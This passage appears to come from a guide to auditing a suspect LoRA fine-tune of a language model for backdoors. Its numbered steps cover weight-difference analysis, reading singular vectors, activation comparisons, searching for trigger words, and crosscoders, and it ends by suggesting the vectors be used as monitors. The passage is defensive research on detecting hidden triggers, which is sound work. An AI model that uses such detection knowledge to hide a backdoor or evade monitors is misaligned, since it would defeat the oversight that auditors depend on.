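2. Subtract every matrix and note which ones changed. If the site offers the adapter as a separate file, the product BA already gives the difference, up to the adapter's scaling factor. If a supposed LoRA fine-tune has hundreds of sizeable singular values in a matrix, someone has probably made other changes as well or reordered the hidden units, and the model deserves more suspicion.

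3. If the writing matrices changed, decode their singular vectors, using a published lens if the base model has one. LoRA leaves so few vectors that the auditor can read them all. For a rank-8 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, this means 768 lists instead of 384. If only the reading matrices changed, the activation and output comparisons matter more.

4. Run ADL and Diff Mining on generic text even if the weights have already suggested an answer. Together they need 80,000 token pairs. A word that appears in both the weight and activation lists is a good lead. A word that appears in only one of them may still be real, because a backdoor can be nearly invisible to either family.

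5. Look for a trigger in the reading matrices, and test the most promising words by adding them to the earlier prompts, including the harmful ones. Khilar's score is an option if the auditor can train harmless fine-tunes, preferably with LoRA at a similar rank. This would be an extrapolation, since Khilar tested only full fine-tunes. The score also works less well if the adapter leaves the early layers alone. When Khilar froze the first 13 layers, the top-ranked word belonged to the trigger in only 4 of 8 models, although the top five included part of the trigger in 6 of 8.

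6. Train a crosscoder if the answers have changed broadly and no list of words explains how. For a narrow change, Delta-Crosscoder is the better design. In either case, the training text should include the suspect's own answers and every prompt that has produced a difference so far.

If nothing turns up and the auditor still wants to use the model, the singular vectors can serve as monitors while people use it.
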